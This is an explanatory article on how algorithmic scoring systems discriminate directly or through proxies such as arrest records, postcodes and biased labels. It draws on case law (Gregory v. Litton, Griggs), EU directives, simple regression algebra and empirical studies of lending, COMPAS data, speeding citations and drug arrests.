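# Direct and indirect bias in algorithmic decisions: how arrest records, neighbourhood and other proxies stand in for protected attributes

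## What are direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and a proxy?

Employers, banks, courts and police forces use computer-generated scores to decide whom to interview, lend to, release or watch. Algorithmic bias here means that such a score systematically leaves one group of people worse off than another. The bias is direct when the decision uses race or sex itself, and indirect when it uses something else that differs between the groups, such as a postcode or an arrest record. A proxy is a variable that carries information about another in this way. Lawyers worked out most of these distinctions before software made many such decisions, and one of the early cases concerned arrests.

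### Gregory v. Litton Systems

In February 1968 Earl Gregory, a Black sheet-metal mechanic, applied for a job at Litton Systems in California. Litton checked his references and offered him work. He then filled in a security form that asked for every arrest apart from minor traffic matters. Police had arrested him fourteen times, thirteen of them before 1959, but he had never been convicted of anything. Litton had a standing policy against hiring people arrested "on a number of occasions", though it never defined the number. It withdrew the offer, and both sides agreed that the arrests were the only reason.

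In *Gregory v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1970), the US District Court for the Central District of California accepted that Litton had applied this policy without regard to race. Several hundred of its employees had arrest records. Judge Irving Hill still ruled against the company because of the policy's effect and how little it had to do with the job.

Black people made up about 11% of the US population, 27% of reported arrests and 45% of reported "suspicion arrests". On those figures, police arrested Black Americans at about three times the rate per head of everyone else, and at between six and seven times the rate where suspicion was the recorded ground. The wider gap for suspicion arrests is consistent with police discretion producing part of the difference. Hill made no finding about the cause and did not need one, because any policy that excluded people with arrests would disproportionately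 exclude Black applicants, whatever the cause.

Hill found no evidence that people with several arrests and no convictions worked less efficiently or less honestly than others, and the evidence was "overwhelmingly to the contrary". Litton therefore could not justify the policy as a business necessity, which Hill defined as a practice "essential to the safe and efficient operation of the business". The policy was unlawful because it had the "foreseeable effect of denying black applicants an equal opportunity for employment", and good faith was no defence.

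Hill awarded Gregory $4,400 in lost pay and forbade Litton to ask about, or use, arrests that had not led to conviction. In *Gregory v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1973), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Hill's, upheld the finding and the award but struck out the ban because Gregory no longer wanted the job and nobody else had joined the suit. California's labour code contains nearly the same ban for all employers, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Disclosure of Arrest Records*. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has called Gregory "the leading case" on employers' use of arrest records.

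### The legal definitions

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the basis of Gregory's claim, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment. The EU spreads its list over several directives that differ in scope. The rule on race covers many areas of life, while the rules on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation apply only at work (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*).

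Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Litton would have discriminated directly if it had refused to hire mechanics because they were Black. Hill instead found indirect discrimination, known in the US as disparate impact, in which a rule that is neutral on its face puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

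*Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Race Equality Directive, defines both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs where a person "is treated less favourably than another is, has been or would be" in a comparable situation "on grounds of racial or ethnic origin". The words "would be" allow a court to compare the claimant with a hypothetical person when no real one is available. Indirect discrimination occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one racial or ethnic origin "at a particular disadvantage", unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the rule and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary". Once a claimant establishes facts that raise a presumption of either kind, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate.

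The American wording comes from a case about job requirements at a power station. Before 1965, the Duke Power Company openly confined its Black workers at Dan River, North Carolina, to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job elsewhere in the plant. The company dropped that rule when Title VII took effect, but workers who wanted to leave the labour department now needed a high school diploma, and new recruits to the better departments had to pass two aptitude tests as well. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma requirement existed continued to do the better jobs satisfactorily without one.

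In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The employer must show that a requirement bears "a manifest relationship to the employment in question", and a lack of bad intent does not excuse a requirement that fails this test. Burger also called business necessity the touchstone, which sounds like a stricter test, and the opinion does not reconcile the two. The Ninth Circuit later credited Hill with anticipating *Griggs*, but his version was slightly narrower because, unlike *Griggs*, it excluded discrimination that was "accidental or inadvertent".

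EU and US law draw the line between direct and indirect discrimination in different places. Disparate treatment, the US counterpart of direct discrimination, requires either an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the protected attribute, according to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024). Most scholars of US law have inferred that a developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving race out of a model and not choosing other variables in order to harm a racial group. EU law does not require intent for direct discrimination, as *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the EU's AI Act, also stresses. European courts also count a criterion as direct discrimination when it is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. The standard example is pregnancy. An employer who rejects an applicant because she is pregnant discriminates directly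 on grounds of sex, even if the decision never mentions sex. According to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), UK law takes the same approach, and removing the attribute from a model's inputs does not avoid liability there.

The distinction matters in practice because indirect discrimination is easier to justify. In Europe, an organisation accused of it can argue that its rule is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, but this defence is almost never available for direct discrimination. Showing that a rule predicts accurately may therefore help to justify indirect discrimination, but usually not direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues cite the *Test-Achats* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected the use of sex in setting insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims.

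Courts still struggle to decide whether a given criterion discriminates directly or indirectly. One Danish law requires cuts in public family housing in certain areas. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) explains that, among other criteria, "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" must have made up more than half the residents of these areas for five years. The term "non-Western" is related to ethnicity, although it does not name an ethnic group. In December 2025 the court held that the law may constitute direct or indirect discrimination, as the European Database of Asylum Law reported, and left the final assessment to the Danish courts.

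### The four parts of a scoring system

Litton's policy was a very small scoring system. Its only input was the list of arrests, its score was the number of arrests, and its threshold was "a number of occasions". It had no data on whether arrests predicted bad work. A modern system adds that data, and the protected attribute can enter through four of its parts.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, uses the example of a parole board. An analyst collects records on former prisoners. The inputs, X, are the columns available before the board decides, such as age and education. The training label, Y, is a column that records what happened later, such as whether a court reconvicted the person within five years. A learning algorithm searches the records for a formula that predicts Y from X. The formula then gives each new prisoner a score, which can be a probability such as 0.3.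 The board treats everyone whose score is at or above a decision threshold, t, as high risk.

Race can be an input to the model, where anyone who reads the list of columns will see it. It can also enter through a proxy, an input that carries information about the protected attribute. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a bank whose model learns that people in one postcode often default. If the postcode also correlates with racial origin, refusing to lend there disadvantages one racial group. The choice of what to record can also put some groups at a disadvantage. An employer who looks for degrees from famous universities will miss good candidates from groups that seldom attend them.

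Discrimination can also enter less visibly through the label, the outcome an algorithm is trained to predict. Suppose a firm wants to predict who will be a "good employee" and defines that as "rarely late". If people of immigrant background live further from work on average, because they are poorer, the definition puts them at a disadvantage before the algorithm processes any data. The label may also record earlier human prejudice. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applicants by copying its past admissions decisions. Those decisions had disfavoured women and people of immigrant background, and the program reproduced the pattern.

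The score can encode a protected attribute even when no single input reveals it. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attendance nor age alone establishes a person's sex, but a former pupil old enough to have left before girls were admitted must be male. An algorithm that weighs hundreds of inputs can end up using such combinations without anyone having looked for them.

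A board that set one threshold for Black prisoners and another for white prisoners would be using race openly. A common threshold avoids that, but if one group's scores run higher, a larger share of that group will be above it, and how much larger depends on where the board sets it. A vague threshold such as Litton's also lets whoever applies it be stricter with some people than with others.

### Proxy inputs and proxy labels

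A proxy can be an input that stands in for the protected attribute (a proxy input) or a label that stands in for the outcome the institution cares about (a proxy label). A proxy label is a recorded event that the model learns to predict because nobody has a record of the real outcome. Parole boards, for example, care about reoffending but have records only of rearrest or reconviction. As Tschantz notes, some people who reoffend are never caught and some convictions are false. Tschantz confines his analysis to inputs, which is reasonable for a paper about definitions, but arrests also cause problems as labels.

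A proxy label does harm through label bias, which occurs when the same behaviour is recorded at different rates for different people. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 parolees, and 30 in each commit another offence. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 20 of its 30 offenders, but arrest only 10 in the second. A model trained to predict rearrest from neighbourhood alone will give every parolee in the first a score of 0.20 and every parolee in the second a score of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.15, it will classify all 100 parolees in the first neighbourhood as high risk and none in the second, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. The scores match the rearrest rates exactly. If most residents of the first neighbourhood are Black, the model will also produce a large racial gap without using any data on race.

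If the model uses the number of past arrests as an input instead of neighbourhood, arrests are both a proxy input and a proxy label. The same patrols produced those past arrests, so people in the first neighbourhood will tend to have more of them for the same conduct, and the input and the label are distorted in the same direction. Proxy inputs and proxy labels also need different remedies. An analyst can delete an input and see how the predictions change, but the model needs a label to predict, so the analyst has to find a better record of the outcome or estimate how far the existing one is off.

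This complicates the reasoning that decided Gregory's case. Hill could compare arrests with job performance, which was independent of the police, and he found no connection. When the label is rearrest, a validation study will very likely find that past arrests predict it, partly because the police watched the same people both times. An institution could then cite that correlation to justify using arrest records.

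### Chosen proxies and discovered proxies

Decision-makers once used proxies mostly to disguise deliberate discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give redlining as the classic case. After US law barred financial firms from considering race, many refused to serve mainly Black districts because this kept out Black customers. Prince and Schwarcz also discuss *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), about an employee who lost his job shortly before his pension vested. The Supreme Court treated years of service as distinct from age, though the two rise together. It added that the case would be different if the employer had targeted employees by pension status on the assumption that they were likely to be older.

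A learning algorithm makes no such assumption. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Nobody at the insurer selected the group. The model found that membership predicts claims, which it does because members are more likely to have these variants in the family. Prince and Schwarcz consider membership a proxy for genetic information and probably not for race, because it would stop predicting claims if the model took genes into account, but not if it took race into account. Black customers may still pay more. Other authors define proxy discrimination differently, and some include the use of any variable that correlates with the protected attribute.

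In US law, it matters a great deal whether a firm chose a proxy deliberately. A firm that uses postcode in order to exclude Black customers commits disparate treatment, but if its model comes to use postcode without that intent, the firm faces at most a claim of disparate impact. EU law gives less weight to intent and more to how closely the proxy is linked to the protected attribute. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a proxy was chosen deliberately. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how Princeton Review, a US tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online service depending on the customer's area. In areas with many Asian residents, the odds of seeing a higher price were 1.8 times as high, whatever the area's income. He thinks the company probably just tested prices and kept the ones people paid.

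Computer scientists took up the problem in the late 2000s. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied classification rules and tested their methods on German credit records. They showed that leaving the protected attribute out of the data, a strategy later called unawareness, is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. For example, a rule that refuses applicants from a certain district seems harmless until someone checks the census to see who lives there. In the method described in their follow-up, *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2010), an auditor can look for direct discrimination in the rules themselves but needs outside information, such as census data, to find indirect discrimination.

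Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst introduced the subject to American legal scholarship with *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). As Zuiderveen Borgesius summarises it, they identified five ways in which a system can discriminate unintentionally: through the definition of the outcome, the labelling of examples, the collection of data, the selection of inputs, and proxies. A sixth way is deliberate discrimination hidden behind a neutral-looking model. None of the five unintentional ways involves the threshold, which an institution can change after training. Barocas and Selbst described the proxy problem with the computer science term "redundant encodings", meaning that membership of a protected group is already encoded in other data, which often have a legitimate bearing on the decision.

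## How does a model recover an attribute that was left out?

When a developer deletes the race column, fitting the model gives some of the weight race would have had to other inputs that correlate with race, if race helps to predict the label. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

### The algebra of a missing column

Suppose a lender wants to predict the loss on a loan, Y, from one input, X, the applicant's existing debt. A is the protected attribute, which equals 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. Losses follow the equation

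Y = bX + cA + error

where the error has nothing to do with X or A. Here b is the extra loss that goes with each unit of debt among people of the same group, and c is the difference between the groups at the same level of debt.

If the lender drops A and fits Y to X alone, the usual method, least squares, gives X a weight of Cov(X,Y)/Var(X). Substituting the equation for Y turns this into

weight on X = b + cd, where d = Cov(X,A)/Var(X)

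The term d measures how much group membership rises with each unit of debt. With b = 0.2, c = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the weight on debt rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.35 when A is left out. The extra 0.15, or 43% of the new weight, stands in for A. Anyone who inspects the model will see a single plausible weight on debt and won't be able to tell that it has two parts.

The effect on the groups depends on how well X predicts A. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the lender has scaled debt to a variance of 1. A d of 0.3 then means that average debt is 1.2 units higher in the group with A = 1. If the model includes A, the groups' average predicted losses differ by 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.74. Without A, they differ by 0.35 × 1.2 = 0.42. If debt had kept its own weight of 0.2, the gap would have been 0.24. Deleting A therefore narrows the gap in this example, but 0.18 of A's original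 0.5 contribution remains.

The surviving share, 36%, is the squared correlation between X and A. The same rule holds for least squares with many inputs, where the share of c that survives is R², the proportion of the variation in A that the inputs jointly explain. If they explain all of it, deleting A does not change the model's predictions.

This happens only if A helps predict the label once X is known, meaning that c is not zero. If c is zero, the weight on debt stays at 0.2 and there is nothing to reconstruct. The gap of 0.24 remains because one group has more debt, but any objection must then be to the use of debt or to how the losses were recorded. If c is negative, the weight on debt falls. With c = −0.5, it would be 0.05, and the lender would underestimate how strongly debt predicts the label within each group.

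### Why the attribute predicts anything

An attribute can predict the label because it stands in for something the lender cannot see. *Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) gives the example of race standing in for wealth or access to credit. Better data help in this case because c shrinks when the lender observes wealth directly.

Age and marital status are harder cases because they may affect default directly, age through future income and marital status when a borrower owes more than the house is worth. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law on discrimination in lending, still restricts the use of both. Richer data will not make c disappear for these attributes, but they will raise R². As Gillis points out, a "blind" model may eventually behave just like one that has the attribute as an input.

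Label bias can also make c greater than zero. Where heavier policing inflates one group's rearrests, race helps a model predict rearrest even if race has no connection with reoffending.

The other ingredient, d, is rarely zero in ordinary financial data. Income reflects racial and sex differences in pay. Incarceration lowers later income and credit scores, so group differences in imprisonment carry over into lending. About 15% of Black and Latino consumers in the US have no credit record, compared with 9% of white consumers, according to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau figures that Gillis cites. Analysts can easily measure these correlations but often cannot tell whether they come from past discrimination or a poor choice of what to measure.

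### One strong proxy or many weak ones

What Barocas and Selbst call a "redundant encoding" can be a single input, such as a surname or a postcode, that reveals a good deal about ethnic origin. A reviewer who reads the list of inputs has a fair chance of noticing it. The encoding is harder to notice when it consists of many inputs that each reveal very little.

The usual measure of how well a set of inputs predicts an attribute is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model correctly ranks two people, one chosen at random from each group, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If an input follows a bell curve in both groups, with averages 0.4 standard deviations apart, its AUC is 0.61, which few reviewers would worry about. Twenty-five such inputs, if independent within each group, have a joint AUC of 0.92. Real inputs carry overlapping information, so the AUC rises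 more slowly in practice, but a reviewer who checks them one at a time will still underestimate how well they predict the attribute together.

Some combinations of inputs predict an attribute even when none of the inputs does so alone, as in the earlier example of the former boys' school from Weerts and colleagues. Tschantz therefore allows a proxy to be a set of inputs, and treats its strength as a matter of degree. That strength also varies between populations. A postcode predicts race better in a segregated city than in a mixed one, so a measurement from one place may not hold in another.

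Tschantz also distinguishes a proxy that replaces the missing attribute from one that the model would have used anyway. In the algebra above, when b = 0.2, the model uses debt with or without A, and dropping A only increases debt's weight. When b = 0, the model uses debt only as a replacement for A, giving it no weight when A is available and a weight of 0.15 when A is dropped.

Reading the weights is not a reliable way to tell these cases apart. Many learning methods penalise large or numerous weights, and when several inputs carry the same information, they may select one input in one training run and another in the next. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, warns that this selection can be unstable where correlations are widespread. A postcode may therefore have no weight because the model is using another input that carries the same information.

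### How much ordinary data reveal

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed the protected attribute from seven data sets often used in fairness research, then trained models to predict it from the remaining data.

| Data | Attribute predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 |
| 1994 US census records | Marital status | 0.989 |
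| Statistics on US communities | Race, in two categories | 0.985 |
| 1994 US census records | Sex | 0.935 |
| Photographs of skin conditions | Lighter or very dark skin | 0.895 |
| German credit records | Aged 25 or under | 0.794 |
| COMPAS criminal records | Black or white | 0.694 |
| US employment survey | White or other | 0.682 |

How accurately the omitted attribute can be predicted varies widely, largely because the data sets contain different information. The 1994 census file has a column for family relationship whose values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal both sex and marital status. The community data have 127 inputs and describe places rather than people. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is the only case here from criminal justice. Its data set contains age, sex, prior record, the grade of the charge, time in custody and a COMPAS score,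 but no name or address. Those inputs predict race better than chance, but far from perfectly.

All the figures except those for images come from a simple model that adds up the inputs and does not search for combinations. A more flexible model might do better, so these figures are best read as minimums.

Gillis ran a similar test on mortgage applications that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected. The other inputs, mostly traditional lending variables, predicted whether an applicant was above or below the local median age with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.90. A lender that also buys data on phones, shopping or social media could probably predict both more accurately.

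### Lending models with and without race

High capacity shows only that a model could reconstruct an attribute, not that it does so or that the reconstruction accounts for the gap between groups. Two lines of research on US mortgages are relevant here.

Gillis built a hypothetical lender from the Boston data. The defaults were simulated, so the rates are not estimates for real borrowers. Gillis trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers, using more than 40 variables but not race, and then applied it to 2,000 other borrowers. Minority applicants still had higher predicted risk, and a lender that priced by risk would have charged them more.

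Excluding race can even widen the gap in predicted risk between groups. In another simulation, Gillis assumed that ability lowers the risk of default and is equally common in every group. The lender cannot observe ability and uses college attendance instead, but discrimination in admissions keeps some able minority applicants out of college. The model without race predicted higher risk for minority borrowers than for white borrowers. Adding race brought the two groups' distributions of predicted risk closer together, because the model could then count not having attended college less heavily against minority applicants.

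In an invented example, half of each group has high ability and a 10% default rate, and the other half has low ability and a 30% default rate, so both groups default at 20% on average. Among white people, 80% of the high-ability half and 20% of the low-ability half attend college, while among minorities the figures are 40% and 10%. White borrowers who did not attend college default 26% of the time, but minority borrowers who did not attend default only 22% of the time, because a larger share of them are high-ability people whom colleges turned away. A model trained almost entirely on white borrowers will predict 26% for non-attenders in both groups. Its predictions therefore average 23% for minorities and 20% for white borrowers, although the true rates are equal.

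In the terms of the earlier equation, c is negative here. Race offsets part of the penalty for not having a degree, and deleting race removes part of that offset. This result isn't guaranteed. In another of Gillis's runs the model did put weight on race, and the weight favoured white borrowers, so nobody can know the effect of deleting the attribute without fitting the model both with and without it. Even where including race would shrink a gap, it is doubtful that a lender could lawfully include it for that purpose.

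More flexible methods can widen gaps in predicted default rates between racial groups without reconstructing race. Suppose default rates at low, medium and high debt are 2%, 3% and 10%, with equal numbers of borrowers at each level, and borrowers with the same debt default at the same rate whatever their race. A straight line fitted to these points predicts 1%, 5% and 9%. A flexible model predicts all three rates correctly, which raises the prediction for high-debt borrowers from 9% to 10% and cuts it for medium-debt borrowers from 5% to 3%. If one racial group has more high-debt borrowers and another has more medium-debt borrowers, the gap between them grows, even though knowing race would not improve the predictions.

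Gillis compared a linear model of four variables with a random forest that used every variable except race. As expected, the forest separated borrowers more, but the models differed in both method and inputs, so the comparison cannot show which caused the difference.

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages with traditional and machine learning models. They asked how much of the change in predictions for each racial group came from the machine learning models' greater flexibility and how much came from "triangulation", their term for reconstructing excluded characteristics. In their summary for VoxEU, a website where economists present research, they name flexibility as the main source of the unequal effects.

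Machine learning slightly narrowed the racial gap in who would get a mortgage, but it widened the gap in interest rates, with Black and Hispanic borrowers paying more. Whether a regulator thought the new models were fairer would therefore have depended on whether they looked only at approvals or only at interest rates.

This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that every racial gap in a machine learning model arises because the model has inferred race. It is consistent with Gillis's high AUCs, which measure how well a model could infer age and marital status, rather than race, from the inputs. The result may not hold for other decisions, because mortgage lenders know a lot about borrowers' finances, so race may add little to their predictions, and because a mortgage default measures what the lender cares about much better than an arrest measures crime.

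More inputs can also help groups that older scores served badly. Traditional credit scores count mortgage payments in a borrower's favour but have often ignored rent, which puts groups with more renters at a disadvantage. Gillis cites a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finding that a lender's model with alternative data approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average annual rates 16% lower. These figures cover all applicants together, so they don't show which groups gained.

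### Biased labels and strong proxies

Real data sets usually have several faults at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a gap. Ceccon and colleagues introduced the faults themselves. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they created label bias by changing good recorded outcomes in that group to bad ones. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each run ten times.

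The main measure was the gap in true positive rates, meaning the advantaged group's rate minus the other group's. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with the good outcome for whom the model correctly predicted it. In the census data the good outcome is an income above $50,000, so the measure compares high-earning men with high-earning women.

Even removing everyone in the disadvantaged group from the training data made no significant difference to the gap in five of the eight comparisons. The gap grew from 8 to 21 percentage points for women in the census data and from 1 to 6 points in the X-ray data, and it shrank in the comparison by marital status.

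Changing the labels did far more damage in the census and X-ray data. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the census data as low earners, the gap rose from 8 to 21 points, and when they relabelled all of them it reached 55. In the X-rays, the gap went from 1 point to 9 and then 48. But even with every label changed, the gap rose only from 5 to 9 points in the employment survey, and in the COMPAS data it went from 17 to 15.

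The strength of the proxies accounts for much of this difference. None of the models had the protected attribute as an input, but in the census data the other columns identify women well, so a model can predict low incomes for women while barely changing its predictions for men. In the employment survey, the other columns identify race poorly. False labels there lower predictions for everyone who resembles the affected group, and the true positive rate for white people fell too. Weak proxies spread the error over both groups, so the gap between them stays small even though the predictions are still wrong.

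Comparing data sets alone would be weak evidence, because census records and X-rays differ in many other ways. Ceccon and colleagues therefore also deleted the inputs most correlated with the attribute, one at a time, within the same data set. As the remaining inputs became worse at predicting the attribute, changing the labels had less effect on the gap, most clearly in the census data.

They also report that with 20% of the labels changed, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The evidence for this is weaker. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but in most of them the difference was well within the variation between runs. The clearest difference was 13 points, for marital status.

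The COMPAS result needs similar caution because the experiment treats the original labels as true, so it measures only the bias that the researchers added. If the police had already recorded reoffending unevenly, both the training and the test data would contain that error, and the measured gap would not reflect it. The starting gap of 17 points is also large for a data set whose inputs predict race only moderately well. Risk scores can differ widely between two groups even if the model reconstructs little about race, because inputs such as prior record differ between the groups.

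### Images and free text

Ceccon and colleagues could predict sex from chest X-rays almost perfectly. Unlike a table, an X-ray has no column for sex that a developer could delete.

Written applications pose the same difficulty. A first name often reveals a person's sex and sometimes suggests their race. In a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, which Gillis cites, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. A language model that screens CVs also receives applicants' names, unless the employer removes them first. Even then, the college, clubs, career breaks and the applicant's dialect remain, and they can add up in the same way as the twenty-five weak inputs.

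A language model may be able to infer race or sex from such clues without acting on them. The field experiment isolated the effect of the name by holding qualifications equal, and the same design can test a model. The design is harder to apply to a college or a career break, because these may also reflect the applicant's training or experience.

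## What does an arrest record measure?

Ceccon and colleagues could measure the effect of label bias because they changed the labels themselves. But nobody knows which labels are wrong in real criminal records. An arrest shows that the police acted. To work out how closely arrests follow people's behaviour, researchers need other evidence of that behaviour, such as a GPS trace, a confidential survey or a victim's account.

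### From offence to conviction

An offence ends up on someone's record only after several other people have made decisions about it.

| Step | What happens | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Someone breaks the law | Age, poverty and other circumstances affect offending |
| Report or observation | A victim or witness calls the police, or an officer notices something | Some victims are readier to call, and officers patrol some places more |
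| Stop | An officer stops or questions someone | Officers find some people more suspicious than others |
| Arrest | An officer takes the person into custody | Police effort, witnesses' cooperation and local rules vary |
| Charge | A prosecutor takes the case forward | Prosecutors have discretion over whom and what to charge |
| Conviction | The defendant pleads guilty or a court finds guilt | Defendants differ in their legal help and in the pressure on them to plead |

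A group's arrests per head equal its offences per head multiplied by its arrests per offence, so a difference in arrest rates can come from either factor or both. When police arrest one group at three times the rate of another, as in the figures Judge Hill used in Gregory's case, the first group may offend three times as often, or it may offend equally often and face three times the risk of arrest per offence. Many other combinations are possible, including some in which the first group offends less often but faces more than three times the risk. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) calls arrest a "biased, and therefore flawed" measure of reoffending, and cites estimates that Black Americans are between just over two and seven times as likely to be arrested as white Americans. These ratios alone cannot establish bias, because they don't separate differences in offending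 from differences in the risk of arrest per offence.

Many offences never reach the police. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites survey estimates that US victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Drug offences seldom have a victim to report them. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* (Burns, Caulkins and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that about one episode of cannabis use in 3,000 leads to an arrest in the United States. With so few arrests per offence, small differences in where officers look can greatly change who has a record.

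A stop can also be better evidence of behaviour for one group than for another. *Racial and ethnic disparities in "stop-and-frisk" experience among young sexual minority men* surveyed a sample in New York City. Among white respondents, police had stopped and frisked 41% of recent marijuana users in the past year, compared with 17% of the others. Among Black and Hispanic respondents, they had stopped and frisked 38% of recent users and 31% of the others. In this sample, a stop was therefore much weaker evidence of marijuana use for Black and Hispanic men than for white men.

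### Speeding tickets in Florida

To isolate the effect of policing, researchers need to compare people who did the same thing under the same conditions. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) does this with drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose phones transmit their location every ten seconds (Beckwith, *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*). The study used 19.4 million of these location readings from 222,838 drivers in Florida between 2017 and 2020.

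The researchers calculated speed from the distance between consecutive readings and matched drivers to police records by licence number and time. To decide which reading had prompted each citation, they looked at those shortly before the stop and preferred readings on a road with the speed limit the officer had written down, then the fastest, then the nearest in time.

They also needed to know each driver's race. About 46% of the drivers were registered voters who had stated their race on the electoral roll, and the researchers used these drivers to train a model that inferred race from profile photographs, names, home locations and phone data. A lender's model may infer race in a similar way by accident. Random mistakes in the researchers' inferences would usually make the measured gap too small.

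Minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23 to 34% more in fines. The comparison also controlled for location, vehicle and other factors, so it is strong evidence that the same conduct produced unequal records.

Aggarwal and colleagues also attributed the gap to animus, because they found no difference in accidents or reoffending that could justify stricter enforcement against minority drivers. That inference is weaker. The sample contained only about 1,400 citations, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), so a modest difference in reoffending would probably be hard to detect. Officers might also be mistaken about who drives dangerously, without being hostile, and the citations would still misrepresent how people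 drive.

The study covers only Lyft drivers, who have good reason to avoid tickets and speed less than other people. It also covers enforcement by only one force, the Florida Highway Patrol, as Dean Knox and Jonathan Mummolo note in *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025).

A speeding citation resembles some arrests much more than others. An officer beside a highway, much like one policing a street drug market, sees many offenders, can stop only a few, and has no victim asking for action. The researchers also point out, in a brief for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, that traffic stops are the most common first step in encounters that lead to searches or imprisonment. But a citation does not involve custody, and a robbery investigation usually starts with a victim who wants the police to find the robber. The Florida figures therefore cannot be used as a correction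 factor for arrests in general.

The researchers add in the same brief that recorded reoffending rates partly measure how closely the police watch people.

### Drug use and drug arrests

Researchers use confidential surveys to ask people about drug use. *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* (Mitchell and Caudy, 2015) used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which followed nearly 9,000 Americans from their early teens in 1997 to their late twenties. Respondents typed their answers about crime and drugs into a computer, out of the interviewer's sight.

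Police had arrested 10.4% of Black respondents on a drug charge, compared with 6.8% of white respondents. Yet Black respondents were less likely to have used drugs (56% against 63%), to have used hard drugs (11% against 27%) or to have sold any drug (16% against 22%). They did report more assaults and gun carrying, and they were about three times as likely to live in an inner-city neighbourhood with gangs.

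Mitchell and Caudy tested whether these differences explained the arrests. They compared each person's chance of a drug arrest at different ages, which cancels out anything about the person that stays constant. Race stays constant too, so the method cannot show how large the racial gap was to begin with, only how it grew after age 16. Treating the groups as equal at 16, they put Black respondents' odds of arrest 13% above those of white respondents at age 17, 83% above at 22 and 235% above at 27. (The coefficient they publish actually implies larger gaps at the two later ages, about 107% and 278%.)

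About 85% of this growth remained after they allowed for drug use, drug sales, other offending and neighbourhood. They regard this as consistent with police bias but not proof of it. That seems right, because their measure of neighbourhood is a single yes-or-no variable that cannot distinguish someone who sold on a street corner from someone who sold to friends in a flat. The unexplained part would also look too large if Black respondents concealed more drug use than white respondents did.

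Burns and colleagues show that the racial gap in drug arrests among cannabis users depends heavily on whether arrests are compared with use or with purchases. In a US household survey for 2011, Black people made up 13% of the past year's cannabis users but 23% of those who reported a drug arrest. They also made 24% of the purchases, so nearly all of the gap disappears if buying is what exposes people to arrest.

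Other evidence suggests that explanation is incomplete. Mitchell and Caudy describe a study by Rajeev Ramchand and colleagues, who found in 2002 data that Black users were nearly twice as likely as white users to buy marijuana outdoors and three times as likely to buy it from a stranger. Ramchand and colleagues still calculated that, based on purchasing patterns alone, police should have arrested white people at at least twice the rate of Black people, but the actual ratio was the reverse. The household survey may also miss arrests, since it excludes people in prison and relies on respondents to admit to an arrest. In FBI data for 2013, Black people accounted for 31% of marijuana possession arrests, according to Filter's *Over 200,000 Arrests for Marijuana Possession in 2023, Per FBI Data*. The survey's figure was well below that, at 23%, although the two figures cover different years and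 offences.

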